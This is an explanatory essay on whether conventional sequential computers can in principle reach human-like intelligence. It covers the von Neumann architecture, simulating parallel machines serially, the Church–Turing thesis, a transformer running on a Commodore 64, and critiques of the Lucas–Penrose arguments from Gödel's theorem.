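# Can conventional sequential computers reach human-like intelligence?

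## What is a sequential computer, and what would a ceiling on it mean?

A sequential computer carries out a list of instructions one after another. Nearly every computer in use descends from this design, which engineers settled on in the 1940s. The human brain instead has tens of billions of slow cells working in parallel, with no central clock to synchronize them. Some researchers have concluded from this contrast that ordinary computers can never come near human intelligence, and that only brain-like or massively parallel machines could. Others reply that doing the steps one at a time affects how long a computation takes and what it costs, but not what it can achieve. The disagreement is partly about words, because people use both "sequential" and "ceiling" in several senses.

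### The stored-program machine

The classic description of a sequential computer comes from the mathematician John von Neumann, who in 1944 joined a team at the University of Pennsylvania as a consultant on a planned computer called EDVAC. His *First Draft of a Report on the EDVAC* (1945) divided the machine into an arithmetic part, a control part and a memory, with further parts for input and output. The memory holds instructions as well as numbers, so the program can be changed without rewiring the machine. Engineers still call this the von Neumann architecture, although J. Presper Eckert and John Mauchly, the senior members of the team, maintained that the stored-program idea was theirs.

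The machine's program counter holds the address of the next instruction. The control unit copies that instruction from memory, adds one to the counter, works out which operation the instruction calls for, carries it out and repeats the cycle. A jump instruction puts a different address in the counter, which lets a program repeat steps or choose between two paths.

A program can imitate a very simple nerve cell that fires only if both its inputs are active. In one such program, memory cells 10 and 11 hold the inputs, cell 12 holds the threshold (2), cell 13 holds the number 1, and cell 14 holds the output, which starts at 0. The processor does its arithmetic in a single working store, the accumulator.

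| Address | Instruction | Accumulator, inputs 1 and 1 | Accumulator, inputs 1 and 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Load cell 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | Add cell 11 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | Subtract cell 12 | 0 | −1 |
| 3 | If negative, jump to 6 | 0, no jump | −1, jump |
| 4 | Load cell 13 | 1 | skipped |
| 5 | Store in cell 14 | 1, and output becomes 1 | skipped |
| 6 | Halt | | output still 0 |

A second nerve cell would need a second pass with different addresses, and a network of a million cells would need a million passes. The machine has to keep the outputs of early passes in memory until it computes the cells that depend on them. It can therefore imitate a network in which everything happens at once, but doing so takes extra time and memory.

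### Two senses of "sequential"

The strict sense of "sequential" goes back to the EDVAC document. Von Neumann wanted the device to have as few parts as possible, so he proposed "never performing two operations simultaneously" wherever overlap would add many parts. He based this on the speed of vacuum tubes. Multiplying two 27-digit binary numbers digit by digit takes 27 × 27 = 729 steps, or 1,000 to 1,500 with the work of combining the results. Telegraph relays, at about 10 milliseconds a step, would need 10 to 15 seconds, so designers who used relays had good reason to do many steps at once. Vacuum tubes react in about a microsecond and finish the job in 1 to 1.5 milliseconds without any overlap. Doing two steps at once would have halved the time but doubled the equipment, and using more tubes would have made them slower and less reliable. Von Neumann expected the best compromise to change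 with tube technology. His argument for doing one step at a time rested on the parts available in 1945, not on a theory of what thinking requires.

A strictly sequential machine has one processor that carries out one elementary operation at a time. In the loose sense, "sequential" covers any clocked digital chip that runs stored programs and keeps its memory separate from its processing. "Conventional hardware" is a better name for these chips, since most of them carry out many operations at once.

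A single modern core usually breaks the strict rule. It fetches one instruction while still executing the previous one, though the results are the same as if it had run them in order. A multicore chip has several processors that share one memory, and *Modern Computing* (Gill, Wu and colleagues, 2024) lists this design among the common parallel platforms. A GPU, the graphics processor on which most large AI models run, applies the same instruction to thousands of numbers at once. All of these are conventional hardware, but only a core that finishes each instruction before fetching the next would count as strictly sequential.

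Researchers disagree about how to classify GPUs. Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025), in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, call them massively parallel and worry that AI has relied too heavily on parallel computation. Bonnin, Traversa and Bonani (2020), in *Coupled oscillator networks for von Neumann and non von Neumann computing*, count them as sequential because a GPU handles a fixed number of items at a time, while problems can be any size. They illustrate how work grows with a system of n linear equations, which takes roughly n³ operations to solve. A million equations need 10¹⁸ operations, which would take a processor doing a billion a second about thirty years. A parallel chip doing 10¹⁴ a second would finish in under three hours. But ten million equations need a thousand times as many operations, so the same chip would take almost four months.

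The mathematics is right, because a fixed width can only divide the time by a constant. But the argument fails to separate computers from brains, because a brain doesn't grow extra neurons for a bigger problem, so its width is fixed too.

In *Revising the classic computing paradigm and its technological implementations*, Végh (2020) makes a related complaint about machines with many processors, and calls their way of working "parallelized sequential computing". Such a machine consists of separate processors that each spend part of their time cooperating with the rest. Végh also points out that most computers keep their parts in step with a clock, while the brain does not. These are fair observations about efficiency.

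Brain-like (neuromorphic) hardware is the proposed alternative. Its many small units hold their own memory and signal each other by events, loosely as neurons do. Bonnin and colleagues name two examples, SpiNNaker from the University of Manchester and Loihi from Intel. SpiNNaker still resembles conventional hardware in that it consists of a very large number of small, fairly ordinary processor cores. The two kinds of hardware can also run the same model. *Performance Comparison of the Digital Neuromorphic Hardware SpiNNaker* (2018) reports tests of one model of a patch of brain cortex on both SpiNNaker and a conventional cluster. The energy for each signal passed between model neurons was almost the same, 5.9 microjoules on SpiNNaker and 5.8 on the cluster. Earlier tests with other models had put SpiNNaker at 0.02 to 0.11 microjoules, so this result is poor evidence of how much energy brain-like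 hardware can save at its best.

### The brain in figures

Von Neumann also made the comparison between computer and brain that later ones start from, in lectures left unfinished at his death and published in 1958 as *The Computer and the Brain*. A neuron needs about a hundredth of a second before it can respond normally again. A tube or transistor of the 1950s needed between a millionth and a ten-millionth of a second, which made it 10,000 to 100,000 times faster. The neuron was better on both size and power consumption by a factor of 100 million to a billion. Dividing the neuron's size advantage by the electronics' speed advantage, von Neumann concluded that brain tissue could perform about 10,000 times as many elementary actions as the same volume of electronics in the same time.

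Von Neumann inferred from those ratios that slow, small parts that use little energy suit a machine that does many things at once, while fast, large parts that use more energy suit one that does a few things in quick succession. But a parallel procedure can't always replace a serial one, because some operations need the results of others. Converting a parallel procedure into a serial one nearly always takes extra memory, to store early results until later steps use them.

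Chips now hold billions of transistors, so the ratios for size and power are long out of date. The monograph *Of Brains and Computers* compares the old figures with newer ones and treats von Neumann's remarks on parallelism, speed and memory as more valuable than his numbers. This seems right, because the ratios describe how much space and power an action takes in a given material, not whether enough fast, low-power components would do the same job.

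The brain's side of the comparison has changed less. The usual count is 86 billion neurons. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, traced this figure to a study of four brains, all from men, and calculated that they support only an average between 73 and 99 billion. Another group used the same counting method on five women's brains, and its data give an average between 61 and 73 billion. Nobody has explained the gap, but it hardly matters for arguments about orders of magnitude.

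Synapses, the junctions through which neurons signal one another, are harder to count. *On human nanoscale synaptome* multiplies the number of neurons by the average number of synapses on each, then halves the result to avoid counting each synapse twice. With 86 billion neurons and, for illustration, 7,000 synapses on each, this gives 3 × 10¹⁴. *Physical principles for scalable neural recording* gives a density of nearly a billion synapses per cubic millimetre for mouse cortex and a volume of 1,200 cubic centimetres for the human brain. Multiplying the two as a rough check gives about 10¹⁵, which must be too high because much of the human brain is wiring with few synapses. A reasonable working figure is between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵.

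A signal takes on the order of a millisecond to cross a synapse, but neurons fire much less often than that would allow. *Energetic Constraints Produce Self-sustained Oscillatory Dynamics in Neuronal Networks* gives rates between 0.15 and 16 times a second, with averages of 1.5 to 4. Parts this slow can perform only about a hundred sequential steps in a mental act that lasts under a second, and one of the main arguments for parallel hardware starts from this limit.

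The brain also does some of its work in sequence. Nautilus' *Why Is the Human Brain So Efficient?* uses the example of a tennis player returning a ball. Information passes from the eye to the brain, then to the spinal cord and out to the muscles, while many cells process the ball's movement in parallel.

The brain does all this on about 20 watts, according to Wang (2026) in *How does the brain do more with less energy?*. Other estimates are lower, down to 12 watts in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* (2023).

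### Human-level and human-like

A human-level system can do the cognitive tasks that people do about as well as people do them, regardless of how it works internally. Being human-like is a stricter requirement than matching human performance, because the system has to resemble human intelligence in its breadth and in how it learns and reasons. For example, a chess program that beats every grandmaster is far above human level at chess, but its intelligence is not much like a grandmaster's.

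Some objections look stronger than they are because they confuse a difference from people with a limit on performance. *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence* (2026) argues that people excel at a "dynamical thinking" that no language model or other AI model even attempts. If so, current systems are unlike people, but they could still match people on every test. To show a limit on performance, a critic would have to name tasks that need this kind of thinking and show that machines without it keep failing them. The article also cites the roboticist Hans Moravec's observation that things people find hard, such as chess, can be easy for machines, while much that people do without effort is very hard for machines. This observation is closer to what a critic needs because researchers can test it task by task.

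### What kind of ceiling?

A ceiling in principle is a limit that no amount of time, memory or energy would lift, whereas a ceiling in practice depends on how much of those resources, or of money, people can get. *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* argues that, with present semiconductor technology, a machine far beyond human intelligence would need much more energy than civilisation can supply. This is a ceiling in practice, and the paper explicitly does not claim that such a machine is impossible in principle. A ceiling of this sort rises whenever chips or programs become more efficient, and this one is already well above human level.

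Some writers blur this distinction. Végh, for example, quotes a claim that the von Neumann architecture is "fundamentally inefficient and non-scalable" for representing heavily interconnected neural networks. "Inefficient" means that the architecture uses too many resources. "Fundamentally" and "non-scalable" suggest a limit that no amount of resources could overcome, which inefficiency alone doesn't establish.

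A computer can also be limited by the programs people know how to write. This is easy to mistake for a limit of the machine, because in both cases the computer fails at the task year after year. We can tell them apart by running a different program on the same machine.

The worry that programming would be the bottleneck is nearly as old as the computer. In a 1949 talk, excerpted in The Science Bookstore's *History of the Future* (2011), von Neumann discussed the fear that very fast machines would "out-run the planning and coding which they require" and be left without work. He did not expect this to happen.

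The transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, is a recent example. It passes its input through a fixed number of layers, however long the problem is. Liu and colleagues explain that a single pass can therefore solve only problems in a class called TC0, which are those solvable by circuits of fixed depth and moderate size. Many problems that need a long chain of dependent steps almost certainly lie outside that class, though no one has proved it. The restriction to TC0 no longer holds when the model writes out intermediate text and reads it back, a technique known as chain of thought, because every word it writes adds another pass. The chip and the trained network stay the same, so it would be a mistake to blame the GPU for the single-pass failures.

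### The scenario in dispute

Suppose AI development stays on conventional hardware. Chips keep getting faster, wider and cheaper, companies build more of them, and programmers can change the programs however they like, but nobody switches to brain-like machines. Progress might then stop far below human intelligence, as the claim that such computers can "never come near" it implies. It might stop near human level, either slightly below or about equal to it. Or it might continue past human level.

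If progress stopped near human level, it would be an odd coincidence for hardware to be the cause, since nothing in the design of a clocked chip is tied to human ability. A limit in the programs would be a more plausible explanation, for instance if they could learn only by copying what people had already written. A hardware ceiling would best explain progress stopping far below human level, but a ceiling that low is also the easiest to refute, because a single conventional machine that does the tasks would disprove it.

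Such a machine would almost certainly run on GPUs, however, so it would refute the claim only for the loose sense of "sequential". Extending the result to a strictly sequential machine requires the further premise that a processor doing one operation at a time can compute whatever a parallel machine can, given enough time and memory.

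## Can a machine that takes one step at a time compute whatever a parallel machine can?

Yes, a machine that takes strictly one step at a time can compute whatever a parallel machine that follows a program can, given enough time and memory. The proof is short, but applying it to the brain requires a further claim about physics, which is less certain.

### The Church–Turing thesis

In the 1930s a "computer" was a person who did calculations by rote. The logicians Alan Turing and Alonzo Church wanted to define precisely what such a person could work out just by following rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) gives four conditions for a method, such as long multiplication, to count as "effective". The method must consist of a finite number of exact instructions. It must produce the result in a finite number of steps if nobody makes a mistake. A person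 must be able to carry it out with only paper and pencil, at least in principle. Finally, it must require no insight or ingenuity.

Turing replaced this informal idea with an imaginary machine that has a paper tape and a finite table of rules. The machine reads one square of the tape at a time, and the table determines which symbol it writes there, which way it moves and which rule it uses next. According to the Church–Turing thesis, such a machine can compute every function for which an effective method exists. Nobody can prove this, because "effective method" is an informal notion. The main evidence is that Church's definitions, which look nothing like Turing's, cover exactly the same functions. Kurt Gödel had called Church's proposal "thoroughly unsatisfactory" and seems to have accepted the thesis only after seeing Turing's analysis.

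A Turing machine is strictly sequential, and it does less in one step than any real chip. Turing showed that a "universal" machine can imitate any other Turing machine by reading a description of it from its tape. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* explains that modern computers are universal in this sense until they run out of time or memory.

This alone doesn't settle the question about parallel machines, because Turing analysed one person with one pencil. His former student Robin Gandy filled the gap in 1980 with a set of principles, which *Human and Machine Computation* (Szabo, 2017) discusses. Gandy considered machines built from discrete parts that may all change at once. The parts can't be arbitrarily small, and signals between them can't travel arbitrarily fast, so what a part does next depends only on its neighbourhood. Gandy proved that a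 Turing machine can compute anything such a machine can.

Computers can't compute every function. Programs can be listed one by one, so there are only as many programs as whole numbers. There are vastly more functions, even counting only those that take and return whole numbers, so most functions have no program that computes them, with or without extra processors.

### From rules to physics

People often extend the thesis to claim that a computer could reproduce any physical process. The physicist David Deutsch proposed a version of this in 1985. If this is true, a computer could reproduce a brain, since a brain is a physical system. But the original thesis concerns what people can do by following rules, and it could be true even if there were a physical process that no program could reproduce.

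*The Physical Church–Turing Thesis* (Piccinini, 2011) distinguishes two versions of the physical claim. The bold version covers every physical process. The modest version, which Piccinini defends, covers only functions that a physical system can compute in a way that a user could rely on to get answers. Piccinini also argues, in *Computationalism, the Church–Turing Thesis, and the Church–Turing Fallacy*, that the original thesis does not support the view that minds work by computation. This seems right, because someone can think that the brain does something no program can do without contradicting Turing's 1936 result.

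The brain needn't be a computer for a program to match its behaviour. A program can model a rock warming in the sun, for example, even though the rock isn't a computer.

### One processor in place of many

Suppose a parallel machine has p processors that share a memory. At each clock tick, every processor reads from the memory, does one operation and writes the result. The machine finishes after T ticks.

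A single processor can imitate the parallel machine. It first sets aside a block of memory for each of the p processors, to hold that processor's working values and place in the program. To imitate the first tick, it loads block 1, does the operation that processor 1 would have done, puts the result on a waiting list, saves block 1 and moves on to block 2. After going through all p blocks, it copies the results from the waiting list into the shared memory, which now holds what it would hold in the parallel machine after one tick. The next round therefore starts with the same contents as the parallel machine's second tick and ends with the same contents too, and this continues up to tick T.

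The waiting list matters. Suppose that x is 3 and y is 5, and that processor 1 copies y into x while processor 2 copies x into y. In the parallel machine the values swap. A careless imitation would set x to 5 and then copy that new 5 into y, leaving both at 5. With the waiting list, both reads happen before either write, and the values swap as they should. (If two processors write to the same place at once, the parallel machine must have some rule about which one wins, and the imitation applies the same rule.)

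Each imitated operation takes a fixed number of real ones, c, for loading, saving and copying. Imitating p processors for T ticks takes about c × p × T steps, plus extra memory proportional to p. For a thousand processors running for a million ticks, the sequential machine has to imitate a billion operations. It is much slower but gets the same answer. Since a GPU has a fixed number of processors, a strictly sequential machine could eventually do anything an AI system does on GPUs.

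### How much parallel machines gain

p × T is often too high an estimate, because some processors in a parallel machine sit idle while waiting for others. A better estimate uses the work W, the total number of operations, and the depth D, the length of the longest chain of operations that must each wait for the one before. One processor needs W steps, and no number of processors can finish in fewer than D steps.

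For any number of processors in between, the mathematician Richard Brent showed in 1974 that p processors need at most W/p + D steps. The W operations can be sorted into D levels, so that each level needs only results from earlier ones. If a level contains w operations, p processors finish it in w/p steps, rounded up, which is at most w/p + 1. Adding this up over all D levels gives at most W/p + D steps.

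For example, adding 1,024 numbers in pairs takes 512 additions at the first level, 256 at the next, and so on down to a single addition. The work is 1,023 additions and the depth is 10 levels.

| Processors | Brent's bound | Steps needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,033 | 1,023 |
| 32 | 42 | 36 |
| 512 | 12 | 10 |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 10 |

Beyond 512 processors, the extra ones have nothing to do.

Amdahl's law, based on a 1967 argument by the computer designer Gene Amdahl, describes the same effect for a whole job. If a fraction s of the job has to run serially, p processors speed it up by a factor of 1/(s + (1 − s)/p). If a job takes 100 hours on one processor and 5 of those hours can't be divided among processors, twenty processors finish it in 5 + 95/20 = 9.75 hours, and a thousand need about 5.1. The job always takes at least 5 hours, so a sequential machine with equally fast parts is at most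 20 times slower than a parallel one. This maximum gap is larger for jobs with a smaller serial fraction.

### A neural network layer by hand

Neural networks seem well suited to parallel hardware because all the units in a layer work at once. For example, a layer might have three inputs, 2, 1 and 3, and three units, A, B and C. Each unit starts its running total at a fixed number called its bias, then multiplies each input by a weight and adds the result to the total. If the final total is negative, the unit replaces it with zero. The weights are 1, −2 and 1 for A; −1, 1 and −1 for B; and 0, 2 and 1 for C.

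| Step | Unit A | Unit B | Unit C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start from the bias | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Add weight × first input (2) | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| Add weight × second input (1) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Add weight × third input (3) | 3 | −3 | 4 |
| Replace negatives with zero | 3 | 0 | 4 |

A machine with three processors fills in this table row by row, which takes four steps after the starting values. A strictly sequential machine can fill in the first column, then the second, then the third, in twelve steps. Both machines get the same value in every cell, because no cell depends on another column, and both output 3, 0 and 4.

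Real computers round their numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the result. In the usual 64-bit format, adding 1 to 10¹⁶ and then subtracting 10¹⁶ gives 0, because the 1 is lost in rounding, while subtracting 10¹⁶ from itself first and then adding 1 gives 1. A parallel machine that splits up a long sum may therefore get slightly different last digits from a serial machine that adds from left to right. But the serial machine can add in the same order as the parallel one and get exactly the same result.

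### A transformer on a home computer from 1982

The Commodore 64 has a 1 MHz processor and 64 KB of memory, according to *A 256 Byte Autostart Fast Loader for the Commodore 64*. Its processor is about as close to strictly sequential as a real chip gets, though it sometimes fetches the next instruction while finishing the current one. In 2026 the programmer gizmo64k released a transformer for the Commodore 64 with about 25,000 parameters, the numbers a network learns in training.

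AIToolly's *Soul Player C64* (2026) describes the model as having two layers, each with four attention heads, the parts of a transformer that determine how much each earlier piece of text affects the next one. Each parameter takes up one byte, so the whole model fits in memory and on a floppy disk. The computer takes about 60 seconds to produce each token, which is a word or part of one. At 1 MHz, that is about 60 million clock cycles, or 2,400 per parameter. The processor has no multiplication instruction, so it multiplies using shifts and additions.

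At first the attention heads didn't work. The program scaled their scores down by 17 binary places, which made the scores so small that every earlier piece of text got the same weight. Scaling by 14 places instead made the scores eight times larger, and the heads began to give the pieces different weights. The chip stayed the same, so the failure came from a mistake in the program rather than a limit of the 8-bit machine.

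The model writes very badly. In adunk's *Soul Player C64*, a discussion thread on Hacker News, one user typed "hey" and got back "HELLO! RE SOUNDS ME. MEFUL!" Another suspected that a simple table of which words tend to follow which would do better. Poor writing is what one would expect from 25,000 parameters on any hardware, and a GPU doing the same whole-number arithmetic would produce the same output faster. The model was also trained in Python on a modern computer, not on the Commodore. The project shows a strictly sequential processor, or very nearly one, running the same type of network that people usually run on GPUs, but it is not evidence that old hardware could support useful AI.

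Limited memory is a more serious obstacle than having to take one step at a time. Hackaday's *LLM Ported To The C64, Kinda* (2025) reports that an earlier project needed 2 MB of extra memory to put a model with 260,000 parameters on the same computer. On larger machines, parallelism can be optional. Carlini's *chat gpt 2 in c* presents a program of about 3,000 bytes that runs GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, with or without splitting the work between several processor cores.

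A parallel machine can also imitate a sequential one. In *nesformer*, dbreunig compiled the processor of the NES, a 1980s games console, into the weights of a ready-made language model. That processor is a close relative of the Commodore's.

### The brain is continuous

Digital machines move between separate states, while voltages in the brain vary smoothly, so it might seem that a digital machine couldn't imitate a brain. Turing considered this objection in the 1950 paper that proposed the imitation game, in which a questioner tries to tell a machine from a person by their written answers. He accepted that the nervous system is not a discrete machine, and that a small error in the size of one nerve impulse could make a large difference to the size of the next. But he argued that the questioner couldn't use the difference between discrete and continuous machines to tell them apart. His example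 was a differential analyser, an analogue machine for solving equations. Asked for the value of π, it would give a slightly inexact answer. A digital computer could imitate it by picking at random from 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16, with probabilities of 0.05, 0.15, 0.55, 0.19 and 0.06.

Digital machines can also approximate a smooth process as closely as needed by taking smaller steps. Suppose a voltage leaks away at an initial rate that would bring it to zero in 10 milliseconds if the rate stayed constant. After 10 milliseconds, 36.8% of the starting voltage actually remains. A program that updates the voltage every millisecond multiplies it by 0.9 ten times and gets 34.9%. Updating every tenth of a millisecond gives 36.6%.

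A sequential simulation won't predict exactly what a particular brain will do next week, because tiny errors can grow, but human-level ability doesn't require such a prediction. If a slightly warmer room changed the activity of all your neurons a little, you would have different thoughts next week but be no less intelligent.

Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag gave the objection a mathematical form in the 1990s. They proved that networks whose weights are ordinary fractions can compute exactly what Turing machines can. If the weights can be any real numbers, the networks can compute more, because a weight with infinitely many digits can store infinitely many answers. For example, no program can work out, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. But there is a number whose nth binary digit is 1 if the nth program stops and 0 if it doesn't. A network with that number as a weight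 can read off the digits by repeatedly doubling it.

The mathematics is correct, but it doesn't describe anything a brain could plausibly do. All the extra power comes from the weight, and the theory doesn't explain how the weight would acquire it. Reading the 50th binary digit would require the weight to be accurate to about one part in 10¹⁵, and each further digit doubles the precision required. Siegelmann and Sontag also showed that the number of digits a run depends on grows only in proportion to its number of steps. Because a human life is finite, even an ideal network of this kind would behave the same for a lifetime if its weights were cut off after enough digits.

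Noise further weakens the argument that continuous values let the brain compute things a sequential computer can't. In 1998 Wolfgang Maass and Pekka Orponen studied analogue systems whose values stay within a fixed range and are randomly disturbed at every step. For common kinds of noise, they found that such a system can reliably recognise only the patterns that a finite automaton can. A finite automaton has a fixed number of states and no other memory, so it is weaker than a Turing machine. The brain is noisy, partly because the channels that let charge into its cells open and close at random. Anyone making the argument from continuity would need to find a part of the brain without this kind of noise.

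Noise makes the brain unpredictable, but a source of random numbers can do the same for a digital machine. And randomness doesn't enlarge the set of functions that a machine can reliably compute, because a machine without it can work through every possible sequence of coin tosses and count which answer comes up most.

### No clock, and no time to wait

Végh's point that the brain has no central clock does not easily establish a limit on sequential computers, because a program can keep a list of coming events and the time at which each is due. It repeatedly takes the earliest event, works out which events follow from it, and adds those to the list. Suppose neuron A fires at 1.3 milliseconds and its signal takes 2.0 milliseconds to reach neuron C, while neuron B fires at 2.1 milliseconds and its signal takes 0.9 milliseconds to reach C. The signals are due at 3.3 and 3.0 milliseconds, so the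 program processes B's first, even though A fired earlier. The computer's own clock doesn't affect these times, so the order would be the same whether the computer took a microsecond or a week to process each event.

Two signals may arrive so close together that chance decides which one takes effect first. The program can then pick an order at random, since either order could have happened in the brain.

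A better objection is that a sequential machine may be too slow. A tennis player has to return the ball before it has gone past, and a machine that needed a year to imitate one second of brain activity would never hit it. The simulation result assumes that the input stays available until the machine is ready to process it. The same machine would return the ball in a simulated world that ran equally slowly, so it can work out the stroke and lacks only speed. But people who care about what AI can do in the real world can reasonably count speed as part of intelligence. On that view, a strictly sequential machine might still face a practical limit, depending on how many operations per second it would need.

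Working one step at a time therefore doesn't in itself limit what a machine can compute in principle. If a sequential machine could never carry out some mental task, even with unlimited time and memory, then neither could a GPU or a brain-like chip built from digital parts. The result doesn't establish whether a program exists for every mental task, or how to write one.

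## Is any part of human thinking beyond every computer program?

Nobody has identified a part of human thinking that no program could carry out, but several philosophers and scientists have argued that one must exist. Most of their arguments apply equally to all digital machines, because they can all run the same programs, given enough time and memory.

### Lucas's argument from Gödel's theorem

The best-known argument starts from a theorem about formal systems that Kurt Gödel published in 1931. A formal system consists of starting assumptions (axioms) and exact rules for deriving further statements from them. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its opposite. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system that can handle adding and multiplying whole numbers cannot prove some true statement about those numbers.

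Gödel's proof turns statements about proofs into statements about numbers. Any text can be stored as one long number, as every computer file is, so "this text is a valid proof of that statement" becomes a claim about two numbers. Gödel used this to construct a sentence, G, which in effect states that G has no proof in the system. If the system proved G, it could also check that proof and prove that G has a proof, which contradicts G. A consistent system can't prove both, so G has no proof in the system. G is therefore true, because that is what it states.

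The philosopher J. R. Lucas turned this theorem into an argument about minds in *Minds, Machines and Goedel* (1961). The argument has four steps:

1. Any machine that works by definite rules corresponds to a formal system, whose theorems are the statements about numbers that the machine can produce as true.
2. If the system is consistent, the machine can never produce the system's Gödel sentence as true.
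3. A person can see that this sentence is true.
4. The person can therefore do something that the machine can't. Since this applies to every machine, no machine is a complete model of the mind.

Lucas argues that machines correspond to formal systems because a machine has only finitely many kinds of operation and built-in assumptions. With enough paper, someone could write the operations down as rules and the assumptions as axioms, and the record of a run would then be a proof. His argument also covers machines that contain a source of chance, such as decaying radium atoms, provided that chance is used only to choose between valid steps.

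Giving the machine G as an extra axiom produces a different machine with a new Gödel sentence of its own. A machine that keeps adding such sentences automatically still follows some finite rule, so it has a Gödel sentence too. Lucas compares the debate to a game in which the believer in machines must name one particular machine, and the critic then finds a sentence it can't produce. The sentence may be trivial, but Lucas only wants to show that minds differ from machines, not that they are better.

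### How does the person know?

The weak step is the claim that a person can see that the sentence G is true. Gödel's proof shows only that G is true if the system is consistent, and the machine can prove that too. To conclude that G is true, the person must also know that the system is consistent. But the system is supposed to include everything the person could ever prove about numbers, so they would have to know that their own mathematical reasoning will never lead to a contradiction.

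Gödel's second theorem shows that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency. If people are machines, they can't prove their own consistency either, so to assume that they can is to assume what Lucas set out to prove. Lucas conceded that "there is no absolute proof" of a machine's consistency.

Experts have been wrong before about whether a logical system is consistent. In 1902 Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in the system of logic Gottlob Frege had spent years developing. In 1935 two of Alonzo Church's students found one in a system Church had published three years earlier.

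The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* describes Lucas's replies, including that people's contradictions are "mistakes rather than set policies", which they correct when they notice them. An inconsistent system can prove anything, whereas people don't believe just anything. But a contradiction could be buried so deep in someone's beliefs that they never draw conclusions from it. A program can also withdraw a claim when it finds a conflict, so correcting mistakes doesn't distinguish people from machines.

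*Incompleteness for stably computable formal systems* (2022) extends the idea of correction by considering only the claims that survive all later correction. It argues that these claims are probably consistent, even if people at any given moment are not. Gödel's limits would then also apply to a machine that corrects itself. This makes human error a less convincing reason to think the theorem doesn't apply to people, but it doesn't save Lucas's argument, because nobody knows which of today's beliefs will survive.

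Lucas later tried to shift the burden of proof to people who propose a machine as a model of the mind. In a 1996 talk quoted in Anand's *The Mechanist's Challenge*, he said that if they can't vouch for the machine's consistency, the model "fails at the first examination". But a model can be correct even if no one can vouch for its consistency, just as a doctor can describe a patient's heart accurately without being able to promise that it will never stop.

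Even if human reasoning is consistent, we may not be able to find its Gödel sentence. Paul Benacerraf objected in 1967 that you need to understand a system very well to construct its Gödel sentence. Someone reading 25 characters a second would need about 127,000 years to read a description of a brain that used one byte for each of 10¹⁴ synapses. Lucas replied that other mathematicians and computers could help. They could help construct the sentence, but someone would still have to know that the system was consistent.

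C. H. Whiteley offered a simpler objection in 1962, using the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula." If Lucas asserts it, he contradicts himself. He therefore can't consistently assert it, so the sentence is true, and everyone else can say so. Lucas has a limit like the machine's, but nobody would conclude that other people have a kind of mind he lacks.

If Lucas's argument worked, it would apply to anything that follows definite rules. It would rule out GPUs and brain-like chips built from digital parts as well as strictly sequential machines.

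### Penrose's version

The physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). *Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning won't fix it* (2020) distinguishes a broad version of Penrose's argument from a more elaborate one. The broad version concludes that mathematicians don't discover truths by following any procedure they could know to be sound, meaning one that never leads to a falsehood.

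This is more careful than Lucas's conclusion because it allows that mathematicians might follow a sound procedure too complicated for them to recognise as sound, or one that sometimes goes wrong. Penrose thinks that the procedures mathematicians use "ought all to be knowable". That seems doubtful, since people can't describe how they recognise a face, and mathematicians often can't say where an idea came from.

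The more elaborate version tries to avoid the problem by assuming "I am F", where F is some formal system. *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* (2025) quotes its central step. Let F′ be F with this assumption added. If I am F and my reasoning is sound, then everything F′ proves is true, and so is the Gödel sentence of F′. But I worked this out from the assumption that I am F, so F′ should be able to prove it too. F′ would then prove its own Gödel sentence, which no consistent system can do, so Penrose concludes that I am not F.

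The philosopher David Chalmers replied in 1995 that Penrose's contradiction comes from being certain of one's own soundness, whether or not one is a machine. A person who is certain that everything they believe is true reaches a similar contradiction by considering the sentence "I do not believe this sentence". If they believed it, it would be true, so they wouldn't believe it. They conclude that they don't believe it. But that is what the sentence states, so they now accept it as true, which makes it false. This reasoning doesn't depend on the person being a machine. Penrose's contradiction is therefore at least as much a reason to give up certainty about our own soundness as to give up the idea that people are machines.

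Most philosophers and logicians find the arguments of Lucas and Penrose unconvincing, but they disagree about what is wrong with them, according to *Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument* (2019). One recent objection is that machines can verify their own consistency. *Provability of Consistency* (2026) argues that Gödel's second theorem rules out only one way of stating consistency, as a single sentence about all proofs. On its account, ordinary arithmetic can verify in another way that its own derivations never reach a contradiction. This probably wouldn't reassure someone who doubted arithmetic, since an inconsistent system can prove anything, including its own consistency. A person's claim to be consistent is open to the same doubt.

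### What the proofs of 2026 show

Penrose also makes the wider claim that no computation can reproduce mathematical insight. In 2026, AI systems on conventional hardware, sometimes with a mathematician guiding them, found proofs that people had sought for generations, including one of the Riemann hypothesis. Many of these proofs are written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

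Penrose's argument, in its strict form, concerns truths that have no proof in a given formal system, so Lean proofs don't refute it. A Lean proof is a derivation in a formal system, and a program that tried every possible text in order of length would eventually find any proof that exists. If Lean's logic is consistent, it has its own Gödel sentence, which no Lean proof can establish.

The proofs do undermine the wider claim. No program could find them in practice by trying every text, because an alphabet of 100 symbols gives 10²⁰⁰⁰ texts of 1,000 characters, and important proofs are much longer than that. The AI systems must therefore have been good at choosing which ideas to pursue, which is a large part of what mathematicians mean by insight. People chose many of the problems, and the systems may have learned this skill from human writing, but a program that learns insight from people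 still has it.

It isn't clear that people have an advantage with Gödel sentences either. Mathematicians trust Lean's logic because they understand the ideas behind it and have long used similar systems without finding a contradiction. An AI system can accept the Gödel sentence for the same reasons. To defend Penrose's claim, someone would need to name a mathematical truth that people can establish and programs can't, and nobody has done so.

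Even if Penrose's argument were correct, it wouldn't be a reason to prefer brain-like chips. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Penrose concludes that consciousness must arise from quantum processes, and that explaining it may take a revolution in physics. A standard quantum computer wouldn't be enough, because a conventional computer can simulate one, though usually much more slowly. If Penrose is right, a machine that matched human thinking would have to use a physical process that no program can simulate.

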